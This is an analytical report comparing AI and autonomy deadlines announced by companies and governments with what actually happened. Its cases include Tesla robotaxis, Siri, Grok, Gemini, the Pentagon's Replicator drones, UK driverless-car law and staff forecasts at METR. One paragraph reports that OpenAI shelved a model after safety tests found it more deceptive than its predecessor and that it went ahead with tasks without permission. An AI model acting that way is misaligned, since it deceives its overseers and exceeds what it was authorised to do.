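Tesla's recent near-term dates have held up better. On 21 October Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its AI software, said that Tesla would launch in Dallas "next month". He meant the Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel. Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026) reports that public rides began on 19 November. In September he had told a rider who asked about Cybercabs that round-the-clock service would arrive "next month or so". It began in Dallas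 on 11 November, so he was right if "or so" covers the 11 days after the end of October, but the service used Model Y cars.

Tesla missed its announced dates for driverless taxis but did eventually launch them. By the end of September, its robotaxis had driven nearly 2 million miles without supervision, while Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had passed 200 million. Tesla's fleet was growing quickly. In June it had roughly 50 cars in Austin, compared with more than 250 for Waymo. By mid-November it had registered more driverless vehicles in Texas than Waymo, though a registered car isn't necessarily carrying passengers.

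People who bought a Tesla expecting it to drive itself are still waiting. The company now says it may allow unsupervised driving in customers' cars in the second quarter of 2027, and only in areas where its own robotaxis run, according to UA.News' *Tesla names Q2 2027 timeline for unsupervised FSD in US* (2026), which summarises a report by Electrek. Some owners who paid for the software have learned that the computers in their older cars can't support it.

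### Siri and the language models

Apple presented a more capable version of its assistant Siri in June 2024. *Siri kommer bli Apples största misslyckande någonsin* (2026), from TechRadar's Swedish edition, says Apple promised it that year as part of iOS 18, the new iPhone software. Some customers bought an iPhone 16 partly for these features. Apple later moved the date to 2026 without naming a month. Shrivastava's *Apple reportedly pushes back plans to release revamped Siri to iOS 27* relays a Bloomberg report that the internal target was March 2026. According to that report, engineers were already preparing in February to miss the target, after Siri had misread requests and responded too slowly in tests.

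On a lenient reading, Apple's deadline might be September 2025, when the next version of the iPhone software replaced iOS 18. The slip ratio in February 2026 would then be at least 1.3, compared with 3.0 if the deadline was the end of 2024.

Musk's AI company has both missed and met dates. On 7 August 2025 Musk wrote that its Grok 5 model would be out "before the end of this year", in a post that IBTimes UK's *Grok 5 Leak Reveals an AI So Large* (2026) reproduces. In November he moved the release to the first quarter of 2026. Omni's *Glömda frågan vid hajpen* reports that the model still hadn't appeared in June, when SpaceX, which now owns the AI company, sold shares to the public.

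The company released Grok 4.5 instead (Moon, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*, 2026). On launch day, 8 July, Musk promised another release the next month that would be a "step-change improvement", according to Asianet Newsable's *SPCX Stock Records 3-Day Slide* (2026). Grok 4.6 came out on 12 August, within the promised month (SiliconANGLE, *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities*, 2026), but whether it was a step-change improvement depends on what counts as one.

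In May 2026 Google announced Gemini 3.5 Pro for June, but it never released the model. Business Today's *Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro delayed; Performance falls short of expectations* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the model was weak at coding, that extra programming examples hadn't helped enough, and that Google was restarting its training. On 30 September Google cancelled the model and presented a larger one, Gemini 4 Argon, without a public release date, according to Reuters' *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays*.

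Two days earlier OpenAI had dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief said the model had failed the company's alignment tests. It was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went ahead with tasks without asking permission, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The table omits the model because Reuters describes October as a plan, not an announced date. A slip ratio would also be a poor way to judge this decision, because it would count against OpenAI for withholding a model that failed its safety tests.

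Mistral either met its date for Mistral Large 4 or missed it by two days, depending on which report of the promised date is correct. It opened a preview on 6 October 2026 and promised to publish the weights, the learned numbers that let people run a model on their own machines. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports that Mistral promised them by the end of the month and released them on 29 October. Cybernews' *Mistral Le Chonk AI model tests Europe's AI ambitions* gives the promised date as 27 October. Mistral's changelog gives only "coming soon". The table uses the end of the month because news.at attributes that wording to Mistral's own announcement.

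### The record

This count was made for this report, and nobody has checked it independently. Where only the month of an announcement is known, the count starts on the 15th. For the two Tesla promises where only the year is known, it starts on 1 January, which favours Tesla. "At least" means that the product was still missing, or the forecast still unmet, on the last day for which there is evidence.

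| Promise | Announced | Last day | Outcome | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Products and services** | | | | |
| Apple: new Siri | June 2024 | 31 Dec 2024 | Not out by February 2026 | At least 3.0 |
| Tesla: robotaxis for half the US population | July 2025 | 31 Dec 2025 | Parts of six metropolitan areas by October 2026 | At least 2.7 |
| Tesla: no safety drivers in the fleet | 2025 | 31 Dec 2025 | Some left in October 2026 | At least 1.8 |
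| xAI: Grok 5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 31 Dec 2025 | Not out by June 2026 | At least 2.0 |
| Tesla: seven more cities | Early 2026 | 30 June 2026 | Two still missing in September | At least 1.4 |
| Google: Gemini 3.5 Pro | May 2026 | 30 June 2026 | Cancelled | None |
| SpaceXAI: next Grok release | 8 July 2026 | 31 Aug 2026 | Met on 12 August | 0.65 |
| Tesla: round-the-clock service | 4 Sept 2026 | 31 Oct 2026 | 11 November, in Dallas | 1.2 |
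| Mistral: Large 4 weights | 6 Oct 2026 | 31 Oct 2026 | Met on 29 October | 0.92 |
| Tesla: Cybercab in Dallas | 21 Oct 2026 | 30 Nov 2026 | Met on 19 November | 0.73 |
| **Capabilities** | | | | |
| Musk: AI smarter than any one person | 2024 | 31 Dec 2025 | Mostly false, according to jessicata | More than 1 |
| Anthropic: AI writes 90% of the code | March 2025 | September 2025 | Missed for merged code | At least 2.3 |
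| OpenAI: AI research intern | October 2025 | 30 Sept 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own account | 0.93 |

The companies met three of the ten product dates. The slip ratios can't be averaged, because Google's cancelled model has no delivery date and the ratios for unfinished products are still rising. We can still estimate the median by counting the cancelled model as the longest delay. Ranked from smallest to largest, the fifth and sixth ratios are at least 1.4 and 1.8, so the median is at least 1.6. It falls to about 1.3 if Apple's deadline is taken to be September 2025. Either way, the typical product in this sample took considerably longer than its company had announced.

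The three-in-ten figure is not a reliable estimate for AI companies in general. Siri, Grok 5 and Gemini 3.5 Pro are in the table because their delays were already well known, so the sample has some of the same bias as Keenable's list. Tesla supplies half the product rows and met one date in five, while the other companies met two in five. With only ten cases, even a random sample would give a standard 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65% for the share of dates that companies meet.

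To build a stronger record, someone would need to choose a fixed group of companies, save every dated promise on the day they made it, and check each one when it came due. One of jessicata's readers suggested using a script to do this for about a hundred prominent commentators on AI. Company release notes would help only with checking the outcomes. Mistral's changelog, for example, lists dozens of releases but doesn't record which ones the company had announced a date for in advance.

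### Do short dates hold better than long ones?

Among the products, they did. Companies met three of the five dates they gave less than two months ahead, and none of the five they gave more than four months ahead. If the length of notice made no difference, the chance of all three successes landing in the short group would be 1 in 12:

(5 × 4 × 3) ÷ (10 × 9 × 8) = 0.083

This evidence is suggestive but weak. The calculation treats the ten dates as independent, although five came from one company, and it doesn't adjust for the fact that the dividing line was chosen after the results were known. All three successes also came in the second half of 2026.

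The length of notice may matter less than how much of the product already exists. Mistral was already serving Large 4 to customers when it promised the weights. Tesla was already running Cybercabs in Austin, and someone filmed more than 50 parked in Dallas days before the launch there. Google also gave only a few weeks' notice for Gemini 3.5 Pro, but the model still needed substantial work, and it never came out. When a company says "next month", a useful check for buyers is whether anyone outside the company is already using the product.

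The table doesn't show whether product dates hold better than capability dates. Three of ten product dates and one of three capability dates held, which is nearly the same rate, and the one capability success was graded by OpenAI itself. None of the capability forecasts covered much more than a year and a half. Governments and investors care most about the dates for AI that can do most human work. Those dates are often years away, and the cases in the table are too different from them to indicate how often they will hold.

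## How governments' announced AI deployments have turned out

A company can release an AI product when it thinks the product is ready, but a government usually has to buy one or pass a law before anyone may use it. An official deployment date therefore depends on many people besides the one who announces it. Two such dates have already passed. In 2017 the British government aimed to have driverless cars on the roads by 2021, and in 2023 the US Defense Department promised its forces thousands of autonomous drones and other uncrewed machines within two years.

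### How the Pentagon chose Replicator's date

On 28 August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, announced a programme called Replicator. She said it would "field attritable autonomous systems at scale of multiple thousands, in multiple domains" within 18 to 24 months (quoted in Greenwalt's October 2023 testimony to Congress, *DOD's Replicator Program*). Attritable systems are cheap enough that commanders can accept losing them, and the domains include air, land and sea. Hicks wanted the systems to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops.

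In *Move Fast and Scale*, published in June 2026, Hicks and her former speechwriter, Sherman, describe how the date came about. By their account, a small team wanted quick results and had to find the money between regular budgets, which gave them about 24 months. They could fund the first year with money the Pentagon already had or had already requested, and write the second year into the budget request they were still drafting. They expected to need about $500 million each year.

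An adviser's team then checked whether the Pentagon was already developing enough suitable systems to make the goal achievable within 24 months. They concluded that it was, and their analysis helped produce the phrase "multiple thousands in multiple domains". But this didn't establish how likely the Pentagon was to meet the deadline, because a feasible project can still have an 80% chance of missing its date.

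Hicks kept the plan quiet so that nobody in the department could weaken or delay it. Her staff sent the final speech to the offices of the Army, Navy and Air Force secretaries the evening before she gave it. The department hadn't yet chosen which systems to buy. She announced the date partly to make the department commit to it, which makes it a target, although she often spoke of it as a forecast.

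It was also an ambitious target. Hicks said a year later that such capabilities could easily take five to ten years to reach the forces in large numbers, according to Garamone, in *Defense Community Increasing Pace of Innovation, Hicks Says*. She was therefore asking the department to work between two and a half and five times as fast as usual:

60 ÷ 24 = 2.5

120 ÷ 24 = 5

Greenwalt, an outside expert on defence purchasing, told Congress that the Pentagon's buying system couldn't act on that timetable except in very limited circumstances.

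### Two years "on track"

Hicks told the investment firm a16z that her first test of Replicator would be whether it had met the goal "across multiple domains in the thousands" within 18 to 24 months, and that she was confident it would. In August 2024, and again in January 2025 shortly before she left office, she said the department was on track to do this by the end of August 2025. The Belfer Center study *Is Replicator Replicable?*, published in September 2025, found that the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office coordinating the programme, was still reporting in August that Replicator was on track.

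Outsiders had no good way to check these statements because the department kept most of the numbers and many of the chosen systems secret to avoid helping China. The secrecy may have been militarily sound, but readers can't judge whether work was "on track" without seeing the schedule.

Meanwhile, the budget plan behind the target date had gone wrong. Congress passed the 2024 budget in March 2024, six months late and almost seven months into Replicator's 24-month schedule. According to Garamone, the department awarded some contracts three to four months after Congress provided the funds, which was much faster than usual. A manufacturer that had to wait for both the budget and a contract would have had 13 or 14 months left to build and deliver its drones. For 2025, Congress passed no regular defence budget and kept the department on the previous year's funding.

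Hicks and Sherman write that the programme "did assume a regular process" for budgets. The date therefore depended on that assumption, but the sentence in which Hicks announced it in 2023 included no condition.

### Fielded, delivered or on contract

A week before the deadline, T.S. Allen, who had directed this part of Replicator until earlier that summer, described the results at a public event. According to Brookings' transcript, *Replicator and Beyond* (2025), he said his team had delivered hundreds of drones to the forces by the time he left and had put thousands more on contract, which were still coming off the assembly line. He counted that as "a win and sort of mission accomplished."

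On 28 August, the day of the deadline, Sarah Pearson of the Defense Innovation Unit told reporters that the unit considered the problem solved. It had fielded "hundreds, not multiple 1,000s", Aviation Today (2025) reported. She also called Replicator a prototype effort, which is much less than Hicks had promised.

Allen and Pearson could claim success because a drone goes through several stages before it reaches troops. It is on contract once the government has ordered it, delivered once the manufacturer has handed it over, and fielded once troops have it and can use it.

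| What counts | What officials reported around the deadline | Verdict on "multiple thousands" |
|---|---|---|
| On contract | Thousands | Met |
| Delivered | Hundreds by early summer, with more on the way | Probably missed |
| Fielded | Hundreds | Missed |

Hicks had promised to field the systems, so the last row is the fair test of that promise. Journalists sometimes used a different verb than "field". *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline* (Maher, 2025) describes the goal as to "procure" thousands of drones, so a reader could think signed contracts were enough to meet it.

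The figure of "hundreds" is also less certain than it looks. Aviation Today understood Pearson to mean only the Switchblade, a drone that circles above a target and then dives into it. If she left out other types, the total would be higher, but reaching even two thousand would have required well over a thousand drones of those other types. Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026), a briefing for US lawmakers, also says hundreds were fielded, but it cites one former official and links to the event where Allen spoke, so it is probably repeating his figure. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the programme seemed to have fielded only hundreds and noted that the exact number was classified.

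The Pentagon told DefenseScoop, in *DOD touts 'successful transition' for Replicator initiative*, that it was ensuring the "successful transition" of proven systems to the forces, but declined to give numbers. Hicks and Sherman write that they can't say whether Replicator met its goal on time, because they had left the government seven months earlier. They mention that high winds and wildfires in California had disrupted production at the Switchblade's manufacturer, but they don't claim that this caused any failure to meet the goal.

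Replicator missed its target count, but the drones it delivered could still be useful. Allen described an Army brigade whose commander had no modern drones when he took over. A year later he had several types from Replicator, and in exercises they were among his most lethal weapons. His staff then spent about an hour listing what still needed fixing. Aditi Kumar, who had helped run the programme, said at the same event that thousands of machines would be of little help to a commander without software to coordinate them. She and her colleagues had therefore put much of their effort into software, which didn't add to the number of drones Hicks had promised.

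### Has Replicator met its goal since?

The department moved Replicator to a new group within Special Operations Command in 2025. In July 2026 it put that group, the Defense Innovation Unit and a counter-drone task force under one manager. That November the Pentagon announced that it had delivered more than 25,000 drone and counter-drone systems since the start of the year to Central Command, whose area includes the Middle East. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Delivers Over 25,000 Drones, Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM*, more than 24,000 of these were defences against enemy drones, while about 1,300 were attack drones and 100 were uncrewed vessels. Only the attack drones and vessels resembled what Hicks had promised in 2023, and she had intended those mainly for the Pacific.

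If these 1,400 or so machines are added to the earlier hundreds, the total is somewhere around two thousand, the lowest number that "multiple thousands" could mean. Suppose the department reached it only on the day of the November announcement, 38 months after Hicks's speech:

38 ÷ 24 = 1.6

It could have passed two thousand much earlier through secret deliveries. The public evidence therefore suggests a slip ratio above 1 for fielded systems, but doesn't show how far above.

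The Pentagon remained interested in drones despite the delay. Task & Purpose's *Pentagon's drone strategy calls for putting $54 billion DAWG in the fight* reports that it asked Congress for nearly $54 billion in 2027 funding for Replicator's successor group, to cover all its work on uncrewed systems.

### Driverless cars on British roads

In November 2017 Philip Hammond, then Britain's finance minister, set a goal of having fully self-driving cars on the roads by 2021. The government later moved the date to 2025, and then to 2026. By June 2025 a new government did not expect the full legal framework, and a possible wider rollout, until the second half of 2027. It also brought forward small driverless commercial pilots to the spring of 2026.

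The table below sets each deadline at the last day of its year, which favors the government. Counted this way, Hammond's promise gave the government 49 months.

| Announced | Promised for | Slip ratio from 2017 if the cars arrive on the last day | Slip ratio from this announcement, as of 4 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | 2021 | 1.0 (missed) | At least 2.1 |
| August 2022 | 2025 | 2.0 (missed) | At least 1.2 |
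| December 2023 | 2026 | 2.2 | Not yet due |
| By June 2025 | Second half of 2027 | 2.5 | Not yet due |

The last figure comes from the 121 months between Hammond's announcement and the end of 2027:

121 ÷ 49 = 2.5

Each later date was about two and a half to three and a half years away when ministers announced it, so a reader who saw only the latest date would not have guessed that the whole wait could last ten years.

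#### Did the pilots begin?

The government opened the pilot scheme to applications on 22 May 2026, near the end of spring. The Department for Transport's *Passengers one step closer to booking taxi and bus-style self-driving vehicles* (2026) said passengers could book journeys "later this year". Operators would first need to pass government safety checks and get consent from local transport authorities, such as Transport for London.

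In September Uber and Wayve, a British self-driving software company, launched London's first self-driving taxi service, according to Associated Press' *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets as Europe weighs more* (2026). A driver sat in each car, ready to take over. The companies used ordinary minicab licences rather than the new pilot scheme. Under these licences, a qualified driver must be present and remains responsible for the car, according to LBC's *Fleet of London self-driving 'robotaxis' given minicab licences*. Popa's *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (2026) reported on 4 September that the driverless permit route was still unused.

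Whether the government met its spring date therefore depends on what it had promised. It had 355 days from announcing the earlier pilots on 10 June 2025 to the end of May. It opened applications after 346 of them, but after 451 days no passenger had taken a driverless ride under the scheme:

346 ÷ 355 = 0.97

451 ÷ 355 = 1.27

The scheme opened on time, but passengers couldn't ride in a car without a driver that spring. Driverless taxis still hadn't arrived in September, though someone who read only that month's headlines might have thought they had arrived a few months late.

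#### Late law or late technology?

By 4 September 2026, driverless cars were 56 months behind the target set in 2017. Companies had no permit scheme to apply to for the first 53 of those months. Parliament did not pass the main law, the Automated Vehicles Act, until May 2024, and ministers took another two years to open the pilots.

The law didn't necessarily cause 53 months of the delay, because the cars may not have been ready either. Overlapping delays can't be added together, and removing one of them might have changed very little. By May 2026 Waymo was providing more than 500,000 rides a week in eleven American metropolitan areas, so the technology worked there, but this doesn't show that the same cars could have coped with London in 2021.

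Since the scheme opened, the companies' plans have made it clearer what is holding each of them back. According to Bloomberg's *Uber and Wayve win licences for supervised robotaxis in London*, Wayve intends to go fully driverless in future cars built by Nissan, so it would not have been ready for a driverless service this summer even with a permit. Waymo was testing in London in August and planned to carry passengers without a driver before the end of 2026. If Waymo is ready but still has no permit in January, the approval process becomes the more likely cause of the delay. The Chinese company Baidu had only just begun testing and expected to open to the public in 2027.

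The law does explain why the 2025 date was so unrealistic. When ministers announced it in August 2022, they had 40 months to pass an act, write the detailed rules, approve the cars and get them on the road. The government now expects the rules alone to take between 37 and 43 months from the passing of the act:

May 2024 to July 2027 = 37 months

May 2024 to December 2027 = 43 months

Although nobody in 2022 could have known these figures exactly, a reader could have found that Parliament hadn't yet received a bill. That was good reason to doubt the date, however fast the technology was improving.

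If Waymo or another operator starts carrying passengers without a driver by 31 December 2026, a lenient judge could say that Britain met the 2026 date. Hammond's slip ratio would then stop at about 2.2. A stricter judge would wait for the wider rollout, since a small taxi pilot in one city is less than what most people understood by self-driving cars on British roads.

### Why government dates differ from company dates

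#### Procurement

A working demonstration is weaker evidence for a government's date than for a company's. Hicks and Sherman describe an earlier Pentagon scheme that field-tested 23 projects, of which nine (39%) were mature enough to pass to the armed forces for further development and production. Those nine still needed funding. A company can announce a date knowing roughly how much it can spend, while a ministry may have to wait for a legislature that passes the budget six months late. For a military system, the useful evidence is a signed contract with a delivery schedule, followed by a count of what has arrived.

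#### Changes of government

Hicks left office seven months before Replicator's deadline, and Hammond left the Treasury more than two years before his own deadline. Elon Musk, who promised a million robotaxis for 2020, still runs Tesla. After an official leaves, the successor can treat a missed date as a predecessor's mistake and announce a new one. Replicator survived the change of president, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth praised its progress in June 2025. But five months later his department told The Washington Times that the programme was one of many examples of going around the normal buying system, and that his reforms were meant to make such workarounds unnecessary.

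A change of leaders can also delay the work itself. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026) that inconsistent leadership and shifting priorities had slowed the US Navy's efforts to build autonomous vessels. The vessels also had to compete for funding with ships, submarines and aircraft carriers, which left little money to develop and field them.

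#### Outside audit

Governments have auditors who can demand internal records, so Replicator was in principle subject to a much tougher review than OpenAI's research intern, which OpenAI assessed itself. The Pentagon's inspector general evaluated Replicator's first group of systems and issued a report on 2 September 2025, five days after the program's deadline.

The DOD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Replicator 1.1 Initiative's Selected All-Domain, Attritable Autonomous Systems' Ability* (2025) is classified, and the office has released no redacted version. Its title suggests that it examines whether the chosen systems could meet the needs of US commanders in the Pacific, rather than how many were delivered. A drone programme could meet those needs with a few hundred excellent machines, or fail to meet them with five thousand poor ones. The Congressional Research Service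 has pointed out that Congress could require regular reports on Replicator or ask the GAO to review it.

Audits also take time to reach the public. The GAO finished its classified report on the Navy in March 2025 and published a summary 15 months later, when all three of its recommendations were still open. The Navy's plans had changed by then, but the summary is still useful for judging the next date the Navy announces, because it describes obstacles the Navy has yet to remove.

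Auditors can also warn when officials are meeting dates by cutting corners. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that in June 2026 the GAO found the push risked outpacing the independent office that checks whether the weapons work. A department under pressure to meet a target could deliver thousands of drones on time, giving it a perfect slip ratio of 1, and learn only afterwards that they fail in bad weather.

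## What technical staff expected when the date was announced

When a company misses a date, its engineers may have believed in that date or doubted it from the start. The difference matters when judging the company's next date, because asking the engineers would have produced a better forecast if they had doubts, but not if they made the same mistake as their leaders. Telling the two cases apart requires an estimate that staff gave before anyone knew the outcome, because after a failure many people remember having seen it coming.

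Such estimates seldom become public. The best-documented case is Tesla's, and there is weaker evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic.

### What Tesla's engineers told California

In December 2020 Elon Musk said at an award ceremony that he was "extremely confident" Tesla would achieve full autonomy and give it to customers the following year. Asked whether he meant Level 5, at which a car never needs a human to step in, he said yes. On an earnings call in January 2021 he said he was "highly confident" that the car would drive itself more reliably than a person that year. NBC Bay Area compared both statements with what Tesla's engineers told a regulator a few weeks later.

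The regulator was California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars. On 9 March 2021, four of its officials held a half-hour call with four people from Tesla. The officials asked CJ Moore, the company's director of Autopilot software, to address Musk's Level 5 date from an engineering perspective. In notes the DMV later released, Miguel Acosta, who ran its autonomous vehicles branch, wrote: "Elon's tweet does not match engineering reality per CJ" (California DMV, 2021).

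Tesla's cars were then at Level 2, where a driver has to stay ready to take over at any moment. According to the notes, they would have to travel about 1 or 2 million miles between driver interventions to reach the higher levels. The Tesla representatives said Musk was extrapolating from how fast the software had been improving. They couldn't say whether that rate would bring the cars to Level 5 by the end of the year.

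The same notes show how far Tesla was from being able to prove such a thing. It was testing its city-driving software in 824 cars, most of them driven by employees, and these had covered just over 153,000 miles in total. Even if no driver had ever stepped in, that was less than a sixth of the lower figure:

153,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.153

Tesla also told the officials that it would know well before a release when its cars were getting close to Level 3. In March it was still "firmly in L2", with less than ten months to go.

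The engineers didn't give a date or a probability of their own. They and Musk saw the same rate of improvement, but he was extremely confident that it would continue for long enough, and they didn't know whether it would. That difference in confidence can't be converted into months.

Electrek, a news site that covers electric cars, thought the press had overblown the memo, because engineers will obviously speak more carefully to a regulator than Musk does on Twitter. Tesla also had an interest in describing its software as driver assistance, because it would need permits for any feature at Level 3 or above, as Acosta reminded the company in a letter that April. The famous sentence is Acosta's summary, not a quotation from Moore.

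These objections are fair, but they don't explain the mileage figure. An engineer who only wanted to reassure a regulator could have said that the cars were at Level 2 and nothing more.

Musk's date passed without Level 5, and at the end of November 2026 Tesla's customers were still waiting. Counting from the middle of December 2020, 71.5 months had gone by on a promise of 12.5:

71.5 ÷ 12.5 = 5.7

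Outsiders could have used the engineers' view almost eight months before the deadline. PlainSite, a legal transparency group, obtained the notes through a public records request and published them on 6 May 2021. The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla engineer told California DMV that Elon Musk overstated self-driving capability* (2021) described them as a rare look at how Autopilot engineers had to reconcile their boss's expectations with regulators' concerns. The mileage condition was the most useful part for a reader that May, because anyone could ask Tesla about it again in the autumn.

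### OpenAI's chief scientist gave the dates himself

OpenAI's dates for an AI research intern and a more capable AI researcher came from its senior scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as well as its chief executive, Sam Altman. On a livestream with Altman in October 2025, Pachocki gave September 2026 for the intern and March 2028 for the researcher, according to The Information's *How Realistic is OpenAI's 2028 Timeline for Automating AI Research Itself?* The article calls this a "very specific prediction", though Pachocki had presented the dates as internal goals. Redwood Research quotes him as adding that "this is currently how we plan and organize".

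So there was no visible gap between the official view and the technical one. That rules out the possibility that the chief executive announced a date the head of research didn't recognise. It is much weaker evidence of what OpenAI's researchers expected. Pachocki is an executive too, and a research leader who sets a goal for hundreds of people may privately give it a 40% chance. Some of those people may have given it 10%, and others may have expected to meet it by the spring.

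Pachocki also had more influence over whether the date was met than Moore had over Musk's. A chief scientist helps decide which projects get people and computing power, so his date is partly a plan, and he can move resources if the work falls behind. In November 2026, two months after declaring the intern goal met, OpenAI said it was "making strong progress" towards the 2028 goal, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

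### Whose view was Anthropic's date?

Anthropic wrote in March 2025 that "we" expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, though that "we" may have included very few people. Redwood Research published Ryan Greenblatt's check of the prediction in November 2025. He wrote that he knew of nobody at Anthropic with timelines this short except Dario Amodei and Jack Clark. He thought many of their colleagues expected powerful AI only somewhat later.

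This is second-hand evidence. Greenblatt didn't say how many people he had in mind or what "somewhat" meant, and he was writing eight months after the announcement, which is long enough for views about AI to change a lot. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* compares forecasts that prominent people in the field made at several points from 2023 to April 2026. Several of them moved their dates later during 2025, but everyone on the chart who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. A staff estimate from April 2026 could therefore look more optimistic than an official date from the year before simply because staff made it more recently.

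FutureSearch counts Amodei among those whose dates moved later, but Greenblatt had seen no public evidence of such a change. FutureSearch admits it had to stretch its definition of AGI to fit some of the people on its chart. If it is right about Amodei, Anthropic's website still gave a date that its chief executive no longer expected.

More evidence from inside the company appeared in November 2026. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, responded that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though he found it hard to say exactly how much AI was helping. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating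 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement, which gives no date for powerful AI.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) might have been the best public source on what Anthropic's researchers expect, but the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could help rivals speed up. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

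The Indian Express reported that, in informal polls and interviews, employees who used the company's best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That is far above the 1.9-fold rise in the pace of progress, but the two figures measure different things. A researcher can write code 12 times as fast and still wait a week for an experiment to finish. People also judge their own productivity badly, which is one reason METR (2026) had given little weight to an earlier, smaller survey of Anthropic's staff. Using the 12-fold figure to estimate how soon powerful AI would arrive would give a date that was much too early.

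### What METR's own staff expected

METR's staff measure AI systems for a living, and some of their expectations are public. METR doesn't announce dates for AI, so its staff have no official timeline to agree or disagree with.

In late 2025 Nikola Jurkovic, who works at METR, asked his colleagues to forecast its best-known measure, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes with 50% success. The longest horizon METR had measured by then was 2 hours and 42 minutes. On average, 12 people gave a 68% chance that the horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026, and 10 people gave a 29% chance that it would pass 32 hours. About half of those who answered were technical researchers. Jurkovic thought the group might expect slightly faster progress than METR's staff as a whole.

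The two answers imply a median of about 22 hours, if the probability falls evenly between 16 and 32 hours as the horizon doubles. One reader objected that this was far above the trend. That depended on which trend he used. If the horizon doubled every seven months, as it had most recently, it would reach about 10 hours after 13 months. If it doubled every four months, as it had for a while before that, it would reach about 26:

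2.7 × 2^(13/7) = 9.8

2.7 × 2^(13/4) = 25.7

METR's staff were betting on something close to the faster rate.

They gave these probabilities on the condition that METR would still be reporting a comparable figure at the end of 2026. On average, they put the chance of that at somewhere around 60%. The reason for doubt was that METR had too few tasks that take a person more than eight hours. The chance that METR would publish a comparable figure and that it would exceed 16 hours was therefore only about 41%:

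0.60 × 0.68 = 0.41

#### What happened next

The ruler began to change within weeks. In January 2026 METR moved to a larger set of tasks, and the measured horizon of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from the previous summer, rose by 55% although the model was the same (METR (2026) put the rise for the newer Claude Opus 4.5 at 11%). A change of that size can decide a forecast. A model that scored 12 hours on the old tasks would pass the 16-hour mark on the new ones:

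12 × 1.55 = 18.6

On 14 January, another METR employee published a forecast for the time horizon at the end of the year, with a median of 24 hours and a 20th to 80th percentile range of 15 to 40 hours. About a month later, in February, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at around 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The employee then guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December, and doubted that METR could build tasks long enough to measure it. The retraction, Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, is a good example of how to revise a forecast because it repeats the old numbers beside the new ones.

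By May an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached a time horizon of at least 16 hours. METR warned on its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that it couldn't measure reliably beyond that point with the tasks it had. On 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results from a new set of tests, including tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones.

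The poll's deadline is 31 December 2026. The horizon has probably passed 16 hours, so the 68% looks reasonable so far. But a strict judge might void the question because METR no longer reports a comparable figure. The 32-hour question depends even more on the new tasks. One poll can't show whether METR's staff are well calibrated.

In other cases, technical staff have underestimated progress. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the METR team hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Neither had a product to sell, and their technical knowledge didn't prevent these underestimates, just as it doesn't keep company leaders from expecting progress too soon.

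Even a correct forecast of the time horizon would show only a limited amount about real work, because a computer could mark METR's original tasks automatically and much real work isn't like that. In its November tests, METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Using data released by OpenAI and Google, Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI handles much shorter tasks in those companies' daily work than the forecasts imply. Someone who used the METR staff's answers to plan a research department could therefore make serious mistakes even if those answers were right about the horizon.

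#### The 80% figure

People also quote a broader estimate from METR. Jurkovic polled employees there about AGI while he was an intern, defining it as AI that could automate 95% of the fully remote jobs of 2023. He first reported that more than half of METR's employees had a median forecast before the end of 2030. When asked about the whole staff, he said his best guess was that around 80% had medians "sub 2030", but warned that his method "wasn't super robust".

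The 80% is a share of people, not a probability. If all of these people gave AGI by 2030 a chance of exactly 50%, the lowest that fits their medians, and everyone else thought it impossible, the average probability would be 40%. If they were all certain, and everyone else was just under 50%, it would be about 90%:

0.80 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0 = 0.40

0.80 × 1 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.90

A headline that gave AGI an "80% chance by 2030, according to METR staff" could therefore be wrong by 40 percentage points. The deadline also shifted by a year, since "before the end of 2030" includes 2030 and "sub 2030" seems not to. One reader also objected to the definition. Some people think many remote jobs are nearly worthless and that AI could already do them, so two employees who agree completely about AI could still give different dates.

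### What insiders' bets might reveal

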